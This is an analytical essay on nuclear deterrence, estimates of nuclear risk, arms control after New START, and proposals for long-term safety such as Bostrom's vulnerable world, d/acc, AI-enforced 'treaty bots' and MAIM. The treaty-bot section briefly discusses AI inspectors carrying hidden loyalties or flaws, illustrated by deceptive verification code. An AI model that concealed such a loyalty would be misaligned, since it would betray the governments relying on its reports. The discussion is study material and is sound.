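Britain and France together have about 515 warheads in their military stockpiles, and either could devastate the other, yet hardly anyone worries about a nuclear war between them. Rendall observes that even the prospect of war seems to have vanished within western Europe and North America. Such peaceful relations probably reduce the risk of nuclear war far more than any balance of forces does.

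Deterrence probably made a deliberate attack pointless and gave leaders a strong reason to end any crisis quickly. The superpowers came closest to war over Berlin and Cuba, before both could be sure of retaliating after a first strike, and had no equally severe confrontation afterwards. But the hotline, the Soviet submarines and the shock of the Cuban crisis all came within a few years of one another, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War would have kept the peace even without nuclear weapons. Historians can't test this by comparison because there was no Cold War without nuclear weapons.

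Fear of nuclear weapons also helped to end the rivalry. Rendall says the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made overtures to the West partly because of economic problems and partly because he was deeply concerned about nuclear war. The safety that came from better relations did not last. In Rendall's view, the West wasted the opportunity by expanding NATO towards Russia and bypassing the UN Security Council in Kosovo and Iraq, and Vladimir Putin wrecked arms control by annexing Crimea and invading Ukraine. Many people would put more of the blame on Moscow.

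A long peace can also make deterrence look better than it is. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy cited the fall in war deaths since 1945 as a benefit of nuclear weapons. Rendall objects that the weapons should be judged by expected deaths, which include those from a nuclear war that has not yet happened. Suppose nuclear weapons prevent conventional wars that would kill a million people a year on average, but create a 0.5% chance each year of a war that kills a billion. They would then cause five million expected deaths a year, five times as many as they prevent. There would still be a two in three chance of 81 years without a nuclear war, after which the weapons would seem to have saved 81 million people.

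### Three near-misses

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. Its crew had lost contact with Moscow and could not tell whether war had started. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer on board, the captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo for firing, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer travelling with the crew, helped to calm him down. Other Soviet veterans dispute that the captain came so close to firing it. The submarine surfaced, and the next day the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove his missiles from Cuba.

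On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Relations were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radar showed nothing. He reported a false alarm, although he was not certain. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings.

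On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes, it was clear the rocket was heading away from Russia.

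People who trust the safeguards point out that they worked every time. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might well have waited for the radar to confirm an attack. Yeltsin had no reason to expect an attack in 1995, and Russia could have retaliated even if it had waited. Sceptics reply that much depended on chance. The Soviet Union had sent four submarines with nuclear torpedoes towards Cuba, and Arkhipov happened to be on the one whose captain lost his temper. The Norwegian rocket would have been much more dangerous during the Cuban crisis.

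Rendall, drawing on the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, thinks it is a mistake to choose between luck and skill. A safe landing depends mostly on the pilot and the design of the aircraft, but planes sometimes crash, so it also involves some luck. An airline that flies for long enough will eventually have an accident.

How much luck was involved depends on how likely war was in each incident. President Kennedy put the chance of war over Cuba at between one in three and even. Twenty-six years later, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at no more than one in a hundred. According to Scouras, neither man knew about the submarine's near-launch when he made his estimate, and the evidence available today could support either figure.

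If ten incidents since 1945 had each carried a one in three chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten would have been under 2%. At one in a hundred, it would have been about 90%. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore strong evidence against there having been many incidents as dangerous as one in three. It is compatible with one or two such incidents, since the chance of avoiding war in both would have been 44%.

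People can also become safer by learning from near-misses, as the superpowers did when they installed the hotline. But success can make them complacent. Rendall compares nuclear deterrence with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose managers worried less about small flaws after each safe flight, until the shuttle broke apart in 1986.

### Estimates of the yearly risk

Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war differ enormously, partly because they measure different things. In 2008, the engineer Martin Hellman estimated the yearly chance of nuclear use resulting from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis at 0.2% to 1%. He counted three events in fifty years that could have started such a crisis, or 6% a year. One of the three did, which suggests a chance of one in three. He then assumed that such a crisis has a 10–50% chance of leading to nuclear use, and multiplied the three numbers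 to get his range.

The last number is the weakest because nobody can measure it. Hellman's estimate would have been 0.02% a year with Bundy's one in a hundred and 1% with Kennedy's even odds, a fiftyfold difference. The estimate also leaves out wars that start in other ways, such as from a false alarm in calm times.

Scouras collects several other estimates, mostly about nuclear terrorism. The physicist Richard Garwin, the political scientist Graham Allison, the former defence secretary William Perry and the weapons analyst David Albright relied on their own judgement, while the Harvard researcher Matthew Bunn used a model. Senator Richard Lugar's office surveyed 79 specialists in 2005 about the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world. The table gives these estimates as yearly rates and adds the superforecasters' 2022 estimate for comparison.

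| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Garwin, 2007 | Terrorist bomb in an American or European city | 20% |
| Allison and Perry, 2004 | Terrorist bomb | 7% |
| Bunn, 2007 | Terrorist bomb | 3% |
| Albright, 2005 | Terrorist bomb | 0.1% |
| Lugar survey, most common answer | Nuclear attack by anyone | 0.1–0.9% |
| Hellman, 2008 | Nuclear use after a crisis like Cuba | 0.2–1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Nuclear war that kills over 10% of humanity | 0.05% |

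No nuclear terrorist attack has occurred since these estimates were made. At Garwin's rate, the chance of no attack between 2007 and 2026 would have been between 1% and 2%, so his estimate was probably far too high. Allison and Perry gave even odds of an attack by 2014, so the absence of one is only weak evidence against their estimate.

Estimates of the chance of war between states differ less than they appear to. Hellman gave nuclear use in a crisis a 10–50% chance of growing into a full-scale war, which gives a yearly chance of 0.02–0.5%. The superforecasters' 0.05% is within that range. This is weak support for either estimate, since both depend on judgement, but it suggests that much of the apparent disagreement is about how bad a war must be to count.

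Specialists in the Lugar survey disagreed widely. Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and only 18 chose the most common range, 1–9% over ten years. Scouras notes that intuitive estimates tend to cluster around 1% and 50%, which suggests that people can't judge these odds with any precision.

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has tried to track changes in the danger since 1947 with its Doomsday Clock, on which midnight originally stood for nuclear war. The *Bulletin* set it at two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the first hydrogen bomb tests, and at seventeen minutes in 1991. The clock follows broad political trends fairly well but misses short crises. Scouras points out that the Cuban missile crisis came while the clock showed declining risk, and the August 1991 coup attempt against Gorbachev came when it showed its lowest risk ever.

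### Benefits now, costs later

Rendall calls nuclear deterrence a "front-loaded good" because its benefits, such as a lower risk of conventional war, come now and most of its expected harms come later. He takes the term from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's work on fossil fuels. A front-loaded good is different from front-loaded risk. If the hazard never changes, every generation faces the same danger, but most of the chance of war lies in the future because so many generations are still to come.

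If the risk of nuclear war is a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of one in the next thirty years is 3%. War is still practically certain eventually, so there is a 97% chance that later generations will suffer it. A government concerned only with its own citizens' lifetimes might reasonably accept a 3% risk in return for thirty years without a major conventional war. The next generation faces the same choice and may accept the risk for the same reason. After a hundred generations, the chance of having avoided nuclear war is only 5%.

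A lower yearly risk makes the problem harder to solve, because it makes deterrence more attractive to whoever is in charge. A war could also harm later people far more than the deaths alone would, since it might damage the natural world for the rest of history. Rendall argues that Soviet rule over the United States might have lasted a few decades, whereas the effects of nuclear war could have been permanent. He compares this with Athens and Sparta risking the destruction of much of the planet to deter each other.

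He does not think people are simply selfish. In two 2018 surveys, Americans put their own chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes at close to 50%. Yet nuclear war rarely comes near the top of the public's concerns. When researchers in the 1980s asked Americans why they had not named it as the country's greatest danger, they most often answered that it was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were already problems. Many people also think that other countries are the obstacle to disarmament and that their own country can therefore do little.

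The main reply is that deterrence only has to last until something better replaces it. The political scientist Joseph Nye wrote in 1986 that over eight thousand years humanity may have other concerns and will probably have colonies in space. Rendall accepts the principle, but thinks the Cold War suggests we have much less time than eight thousand years.

Whether deterrence can last long enough depends on how long it takes to replace it. For a 90% chance of avoiding war, the yearly risk must be no higher than about 0.2% if the replacement takes 50 years, 0.1% if it takes a century and 0.02% if it takes five centuries. Hellman's range for the risk of full-scale war is 0.02–0.5% a year, so relying on deterrence for 50 years could be fairly safe, but relying on it for 500 would be safe only at the most optimistic end of that range. Replacing deterrence also requires someone to work on an alternative,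 and Kristensen and colleagues say that all nine nuclear-armed states appear committed to keeping their weapons indefinitely.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz was much more optimistic. He argued that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious because the worst outcome is so obvious. A leader who starts a conventional war can hope to win with few losses, but one who attacks a nuclear-armed state could lose cities even if only a few of its weapons survive the attack. Waltz therefore thought that more nuclear-armed states would make the world safer, and he took the absence of nuclear war since 1945 as evidence that deterrence is reliable.

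This argument has some support, because nuclear powers have been very reluctant to fight each other directly. NATO countries have armed Ukraine since 2022 without sending their armies to fight, and Russia has not attacked the NATO bases that supply it. But India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999 and exchanged air and missile strikes for four days in May 2025. The long absence of nuclear use is also compatible with a risk of 1% a year, as the earlier calculation showed.

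Waltz's argument is weaker for countries that are just acquiring nuclear weapons. Scouras notes that these countries have little experience managing nuclear crises, and that established powers may attack them before their weapons are ready. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Having more nuclear powers also creates more chances for accidents, however cautious their leaders are.

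### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Both countries stopped publishing their treaty data on these forces in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* reports that Russian officials promised to respect the main limits for as long as the United States did. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, recorded just after the treaty ended, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

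Those six months passed without a new agreement. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August that the United States wanted a better treaty that included China, and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. By October the Kremlin was calling for urgent talks. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that the Kremlin's spokesman thinks future negotiations must also take British and French weapons into account.

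On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) says officials had low hopes of a major deal. In their statement, given in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no limits or dates.

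*Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) traces the declaration's wording to a 1984 speech by Ronald Reagan and a joint American and Soviet statement in 1985. Two years after that statement, the superpowers signed a treaty to abolish all their intermediate-range land-based missiles, so a vague declaration can come before real progress. But Gorbachev badly wanted an agreement in the 1980s, and there is no sign yet that the American, Chinese or Russian leadership has come to want one as much. According to *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* (Kang), China still insists that the United States and Russia make large nuclear cuts before it accepts any limits. Xi did propose regular high-level meetings and a crisis-communication system for the three powers, which could reduce the danger even without cuts.

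The world's total number of warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old ones. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of these are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. The end of New START lets both countries add stored warheads to missiles that are not fully loaded.

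China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier, and the Pentagon expects it to have about 1,000 by 2030. China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, and the Pentagon says it has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. It has also deployed some warheads and is developing an early-warning system. Kristensen and Korda think both steps are meant to strengthen its ability to retaliate.

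This could make a war less likely, because no enemy could hope to disarm China with a first strike, but it could also make accidents more likely. China has traditionally stored its warheads separately from its missiles, so a false alarm could not lead to an immediate launch. Missiles that sit in silos with their warheads attached are fixed targets, and a government that expects to lose them has a reason to launch them as soon as it is warned of an attack.

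Deterrence among three powers also makes it harder to agree on arms limits. In 2023 a commission appointed by the US Congress argued that American forces must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time. If this means having as many weapons as both rivals combined, the three powers cannot all do it. For example, if the United States had 2,000 warheads and China had 1,000, Russia would want 3,000, and the United States would then want 4,000.

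Retaliation does not require equal numbers, and China relied on a few hundred warheads or fewer for decades. However, Scouras describes an analysis of past nuclear crises in which the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. The result was very uncertain because there were few data, and the weaker side sometimes won, but leaders who expect more crises may still see a reason to build more weapons.

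AI could affect deterrence through the systems that detect attacks and carry orders. Many of these systems already use AI, although Kristensen and Korda assume that it mainly does supporting work, such as predicting maintenance needs, and has little role in launch decisions or advice during a crisis. Secrecy makes their assumption hard to check. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

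Better software could prevent some false alarms, perhaps by comparing satellite and radar data faster than a person could. But developers can't train it on real nuclear missile attacks, because there have been none. Petrov also relied on his understanding of what a sensible attacker would do, which is hard to build into a warning system. AI that made submarines much easier to find would be a more serious danger, since submarines are the main reason a first strike can't succeed.

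### Whether nuclear war would end humanity

Scouras says that nuclear war is not an existential risk. It could kill billions of people and set civilisation back by centuries, but he sees no credible way for it to kill everyone. He describes how earlier fears of extinction faded. In 1942 physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that it might set the atmosphere on fire, but calculated that this was virtually impossible. In the 1950s people feared that radioactive fallout would poison the whole planet, and in the 1970s that a war would destroy the ozone layer. The main fear since the 1980s has been famine during a nuclear winter.

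Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could cause more than five billion deaths from famine. Even this worst case would leave nearly three billion people alive, and some countries, such as Australia, could still grow food. If a war killed 99.9% of humanity, eight million people would remain, far more than the population from which humanity once grew. Scientists disagree about how much smoke a war would produce.

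Scouras is probably right that extinction is very unlikely, but he is more certain than his own account of the evidence justifies. He says that our knowledge of the effects of nuclear weapons is "woefully inadequate" for a full assessment, and that the true consequences may be much worse than the estimates. His conclusion also doesn't cover a permanent collapse or a permanent dictatorship established after the war. A war might also worsen other dangers, for example by leaving hostile survivors with engineered pathogens and no working institutions to control them.

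The superforecasters' medians in the 2022 tournament imply that about one in fifty nuclear catastrophes would lead to extinction. If a full-scale war has the same chance of leading to an existential catastrophe, Hellman's range of 0.02–0.5% a year for such a war implies an existential risk of 0.04–1% per century. Ord's estimate of 0.1% is within this range.

### Whether deterrence is safe enough

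A risk of this size would be tolerable for a century or two if something safer were on the way. It is much too high for a permanent arrangement, because it is roughly 40 to 950 times the yearly risk that would give humanity a 90% chance of surviving a million years. Deterrence may well be a stable equilibrium, but on these estimates it is unsafe. If it fails, the resulting nuclear war could kill billions of people without ending humanity.

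The previous section listed the conditions that make an arrangement without an enforcer safe. The nuclear powers meet most of them unusually well.

| Condition | How well the nuclear powers meet it |
|---|---|
| Retaliation can survive an attack | Very well for the United States and Russia, because of their submarines, but less well for a small arsenal such as North Korea's |
| Others can detect cheating and identify attackers | Fairly well, since satellites can see missile launches and many weapons plants, but less well since New START ended |
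| Few actors can cause a catastrophe | Well, with nine nuclear-armed states |
| Accidents are rare | Uncertain, with over 2,000 warheads on high alert and a history of false alarms |
| Attack is not much cheaper than defence | Badly for cities, but well for submarines |

Nuclear weapons are easier to contain than most other dangerous technologies, largely because they require enriched uranium or plutonium, which is difficult and expensive to make and hard to produce in secret. Engineered pathogens are much harder to contain.

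Pressure from stronger states also helps explain why few countries have nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that between 15 and 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. This did not happen, partly because the superpowers protected their allies and discouraged them from building their own. In the 1970s, for example, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for their defence, to give up their weapons programmes. The strongest states imposed limits on weaker ones that they did not accept for themselves, although no world authority was involved.

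## Proposals for lasting safety, and how much central control each needs

Deterrence has kept the nuclear peace partly because bombs are hard to make. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a world where anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people today, and the threat of retaliation would do little to deter those who did not care whether they survived.

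### Bostrom's case for central control

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot undo an invention once it is made.

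The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact version, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- Governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
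- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. This is a much lower threshold than existential catastrophe. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

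| Type of vulnerability | Bostrom's example | What might prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mass destruction is so easy that a few malicious people are enough | Easy nuclear weapons | Policing that stops almost every attempt, in every country |
| 2a. Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause devastation | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Global governance that can restrain states |
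| 2b. Very many people have an incentive to do a little harm, and the harm adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases | Global governance that makes every state do its share, sometimes with closer policing |
| 0. A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution and better risk assessment, if everyone able to run the experiment adopts them |

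Bostrom considers milder remedies and finds them too weak to work in general. Stopping all invention would mean permanent stagnation, which he regards as itself an existential catastrophe. Secrecy only delays a discovery that other people can make independently.

Making people less malicious would also help only a little. Nobody knows how many malicious people it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology, and Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of malicious people would avert disaster only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. If the possible numbers span four orders of magnitude, the chance of that is about 7.5%, in line with Bostrom's own estimate of 5–10%.

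Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require much more powerful policing within states and much stronger governance between them. To illustrate the policing, he imagines a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send everything to AI software, which alerts a human officer to suspicious activity, and the officer can send a drone or the police. He calculates that the system would cost less than 1% of world output, at $140 per person a year.

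If a single attack could kill billions, the police would have to stop practically every attempt. If 8,000 people each made one attempt, a system that stopped 99.9% of attempts would still let about eight through. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 8,000, it could miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000. It would also have to operate everywhere, because one unmonitored country would leave everyone exposed. Bostrom therefore thinks some dangers require global governance as well as policing. A country that refused to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, would resemble a failed state that shelters terrorists.

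Bostrom also thinks waiting is risky. Surveillance systems and treaties take years to set up, whereas a blogger might explain, within days of publication, how to turn a laboratory's new result into a weapon. Governments could build a surveillance system early and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that even this could make oppression more likely.

### Objections to central control

Bostrom gives no overall verdict on whether the world should move in this direction, and he lists many of the drawbacks. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority suppress unpopular ways of life. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a pernicious ideology captured it, there might be no rival left to show that people could live better. The economist Bryan Caplan similarly warned in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government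 would remove the free countries whose example has helped to undermine totalitarian regimes.

Bostrom's low threshold for devastation makes this objection stronger. Humanity would probably recover from losing 15% of its population, but it might never recover from a permanent tyranny. Suppose a world government removes a 10% chance of devastation, and one devastating event in fifty would lead to existential catastrophe. The government then removes a 0.2% existential risk. If it also has a 1% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, it raises existential risk fivefold, from 0.2% to 1%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that a policy can prevent the disasters Bostrom describes and still worsen humanity's long-run prospects.

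Central control also replaces many weak potential attackers with a few very strong ones. Bostrom's freedom officers work under close human and AI supervision, which might stop an individual officer from abusing the system, but not the people who give the supervisors their orders. Partial control, such as better policing within states, could make wars between states worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest of these wars have depended on governments strong enough to tax, conscript and persuade whole populations.

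In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes two ways a world government might form. National elites might gradually give up power to global institutions, or one country might conquer the rest. Conquest could follow from uneven economic growth. Britain went from about 1% of world output to about 15% during the industrial revolution, and a similar leap could take a country from 15% to 95%. But rivals who saw this coming would have a reason to fight before it was too late, as the declining powers did in the preventive-war experiments. Creating a world government could therefore be very dangerous, even if it would be safe once it existed.

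The hypothesis does not strictly require a world government. Bostrom asks for a reliable ability to solve the most dangerous problems between states, which one superpower, a world authority or a strong enough set of agreements could in principle provide. Assadi gives two examples of cooperation without a central authority. In the first, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, shared out their fishing grounds by drawing lots and moving along one place each day, and they policed the system themselves. In the second, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

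Bostrom's counterexample is nuclear disarmament, which has made only limited progress despite decades of effort and an obvious common danger. Incentives probably explain the difference. A fisher who cheated could gain a few days' catch in full view of his neighbours, while a country that secretly kept its nuclear weapons after everyone else disarmed could gain power over the whole world.

### Defensive technology

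New technology can remove the vulnerabilities Bostrom describes as well as create them. Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would stop threatening civilisation if somebody invented an affordable defence against them. He therefore recommends differential technological development, which means slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if every technology is eventually invented, a shorter gap between a weapon and its defence leaves less time for disaster.

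Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, built a political programme around this idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised or democratic. Buterin thinks people are freer where defence is easy, citing Switzerland, whose mountains helped protect its self-government. He wants inventors to make defence easier elsewhere through better protection against disease, more secure software, more resilient supplies of essential goods, and tools that help people judge what is true.

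Protection against pathogens shows how lasting safety could work without surveillance. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. Suppose each infects three. If cleaner indoor air prevents half of the infections and rapid testing prevents half of the rest, the average falls to 0.75 and the epidemic dies out. Even if an attacker infected 10,000 people at the start, the total would be only about 40,000 infections. Nobody has to identify the attacker, and the same measures work against natural diseases and laboratory leaks.

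But if each infected person would otherwise infect twelve others, as with measles, the same measures would reduce this only to three, and the epidemic would keep growing. Stopping it would require preventing about 92% of infections. An attacker could also choose a pathogen that spreads by a different route, such as one that lives in soil and water and infects crops. Defenders would need to anticipate such choices or have protection general enough to work against pathogens they did not anticipate.

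Most of this defence requires no world authority. National regulators can enforce ventilation standards for buildings, and one country's failure to do so would not disable another's filters. Controls on dangerous materials are more centralised. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. This would leave most people alone, but it would stop working if anyone could build a cheap synthesis machine at home.

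AI is a harder case for d/acc. Secure software would make it more difficult for a hostile AI to break into computers, but a superintelligent system could attack in ways nobody had prepared for. Buterin recognised this in *d/acc: one year later* (2025), where he proposed a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. In the strictest version, large AI computers would keep running only if three international bodies each signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover all the machines or none, so the bodies could not favour particular owners.

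This is a narrow form of central control, since the three bodies could not read anyone's messages or choose which companies survived. But any one of them could stop the world's large AI systems by withholding its signature. Governments would also have to make every large chip manufacturer install the lock, and find anyone who removed it. The programme starts with air filters and secure software, but for AI, which Ord considers the largest danger, it ends up with something like a global off switch.

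### Treaties enforced by AI

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman says AI could be more transparent than people. Rival governments can't see into a foreign leader's mind to check whether a promise is sincere, but they might be able to examine an AI system and verify to one another that it works in a particular way. This could allow agreements that no government would trust today.

Assadi explains the problem this would solve. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Both would do better to divide what they are arguing about 60 to 40 than to fight. But the stronger country will be stronger still once it has its share, and nothing stops it from then demanding more, so the weaker country may prefer to fight now, while it still has a 40% chance of winning. To avoid war, the stronger country needs a way to make a promise it cannot later break.

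Bostrom and Shulman have suggested that rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement autonomously. Engineers from both sides would inspect the design, the training data and the finished system, then install copies in each country's laboratories and military bases to look for violations. A copy that reported only whether a country was complying would not reveal the country's other secrets. This could make it easier to inspect weapons while keeping them hidden from an attacker.

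Assadi thinks adversaries may find it very hard to trust a machine they built together. In 2015, the Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write software that looked honest but contained a hidden trick. The software was supposed to check dismantled nuclear weapons by comparing their radiation measurements with those from a genuine warhead. The winning program secretly changed how much of the data it compared, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country using it could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

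That program was ordinary code, which an expert can read line by line. Modern AI systems consist of billions of numbers that no one can read this way, so a hidden loyalty might be much harder to find. Assadi also doubts the common assumption that advanced AI systems will easily prove their intentions to one another by sharing their code, since they may understand their own workings little better than people understand their brains. Shulman notes that someone who asks an AI model how to regulate the company that made it has good reason to be suspicious if it recommends rules that favour the company.

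Using many copies of one system would add little protection. If there is a 1% chance that the design contains a hidden flaw, there is a 1% chance that every copy has it. Independently built inspectors would be safer. If three systems each miss 10% of violations, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only 0.1% of them. But if each also raises a false alarm in 1% of inspections, about 3% of inspections will produce at least one, and governments would need a calm way to resolve them.

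Whether such a treaty avoids central control depends on what the AI is allowed to do. If it only reports violations and leaves governments to respond, power remains divided, but the treaty can fail if they are unwilling to punish a strong country. If it can disable weapons or arrest people in every country, and no government can switch it off, it is a central controller with fixed instructions, even if its copies run in different capitals. An intermediate design might let any large majority of countries shut the AI down, but a majority could also do so to escape the treaty.

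Under a less ambitious proposal, which Assadi takes from work on environmental treaties, each country would deposit a large sum and lose it if it broke the agreement. This requires no robots, but a neutral party would have to hold the money and decide who cheated. A deposit could deter modest violations, but it would do little to deter a country that expected cheating to make it the dominant power, since that country could then take the money back.

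### Deterrence between AI powers

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence for AI called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain dominance by building superintelligent AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. The threat of sabotage would keep any state from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already more or less in this position, because a large AI project is easy to damage.

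Under the proposal, states would make the arrangement more stable by agreeing which projects would justify sabotage, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. The proposal also includes keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other small groups, since threatening data centres does not deter someone who has stolen a finished model.

Nuclear weapons are stabilising when they can survive an attack, but MAIM works only if AI projects can't. A saboteur with an independent 90% chance of disabling each data centre has a 90% chance of stopping a project that has only one. If the project has twenty, and could continue at any one of them, the chance falls to 12%. States therefore have a reason to spread out or bury their computers, which weakens the arrangement.

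Detection is also harder than with missiles. A satellite can see a data centre but not what the software inside is learning. Suppose a secret project needs six months to achieve a decisive advantage, while rivals take a year on average to discover such projects. If the chance of discovery is constant over time, rivals have a 39% chance of finding the project within those six months. The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, doubted that states could judge how close a rival was, or that sabotage could do more than delay it without risking a wider war. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states would need to agree on a limit well short of the dangerous point, so that they had time to notice a violation and respond.

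A government that sees only ambiguous signs would face the same pressure as in Schelling's burglar example. If it waits for proof, it may lose the ability to act, but if it attacks on suspicion, it may start a war between nuclear powers over a harmless project.

Delay could still be valuable. Shulman expects the most dangerous period to come when AI systems are automating the work of improving AI and might be able to undermine nuclear deterrence. He thinks giving people two years instead of two months to make those systems safe could make an enormous difference. But MAIM by itself gives them no reason to spend the time that way, and it leaves open how the standoff ends. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a project that now takes 100,000 chips would take about 400 after five years. Far more groups could then attempt it, and rivals could not watch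 them all.

MAIM puts no authority above the great powers. Smaller countries might still see it as central control, since the states best able to sabotage others would in effect decide who could build advanced AI. If one of these states learned to protect its own projects while disabling everyone else's, it would become the singleton that the arrangement was supposed to prevent.

### How a stable order can be bad

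Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could make institutions last far longer than historical states, which rarely lasted more than a few centuries. They concluded that people could preserve a detailed description of their values for a very long time and build AI institutions that would competently pursue those values until some outside force intervened. They thought such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself.

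Assadi, who draws on their work, explains why AI would succeed where constitutions fail. People die, and their successors often disagree with them, whereas an AI system need not age. It could copy itself, and if its goals began to drift, its operators could restore an earlier version. Digital error correction would protect the stored values. Suppose seven computers hold the same record, each has a 0.1% chance a year of corrupting a given entry, and any differences are settled each year by majority vote. For an error to survive, at least four computers would have to make the same mistake in the same year. If their faults are independent, the chance of this in any given year is about one in 29 billion.

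The same durability could protect a good order or a terrible one. Error correction preserves whatever people wrote down, including their mistakes.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which safety costs too much. Advanced bioweapons have made it possible for small terrorist groups to kill everyone, and governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But cultural and moral diversity also falls, and the increased authoritarian control is permanent, so the future is worth 5% less at all times. If *V* is the value of a future without the world government, the choice looks like this:

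| | Chance of avoiding extinction from bioterrorism | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 99% | *V* | 0.99*V* |
| World government | 100% | 0.95*V* | 0.95*V* |

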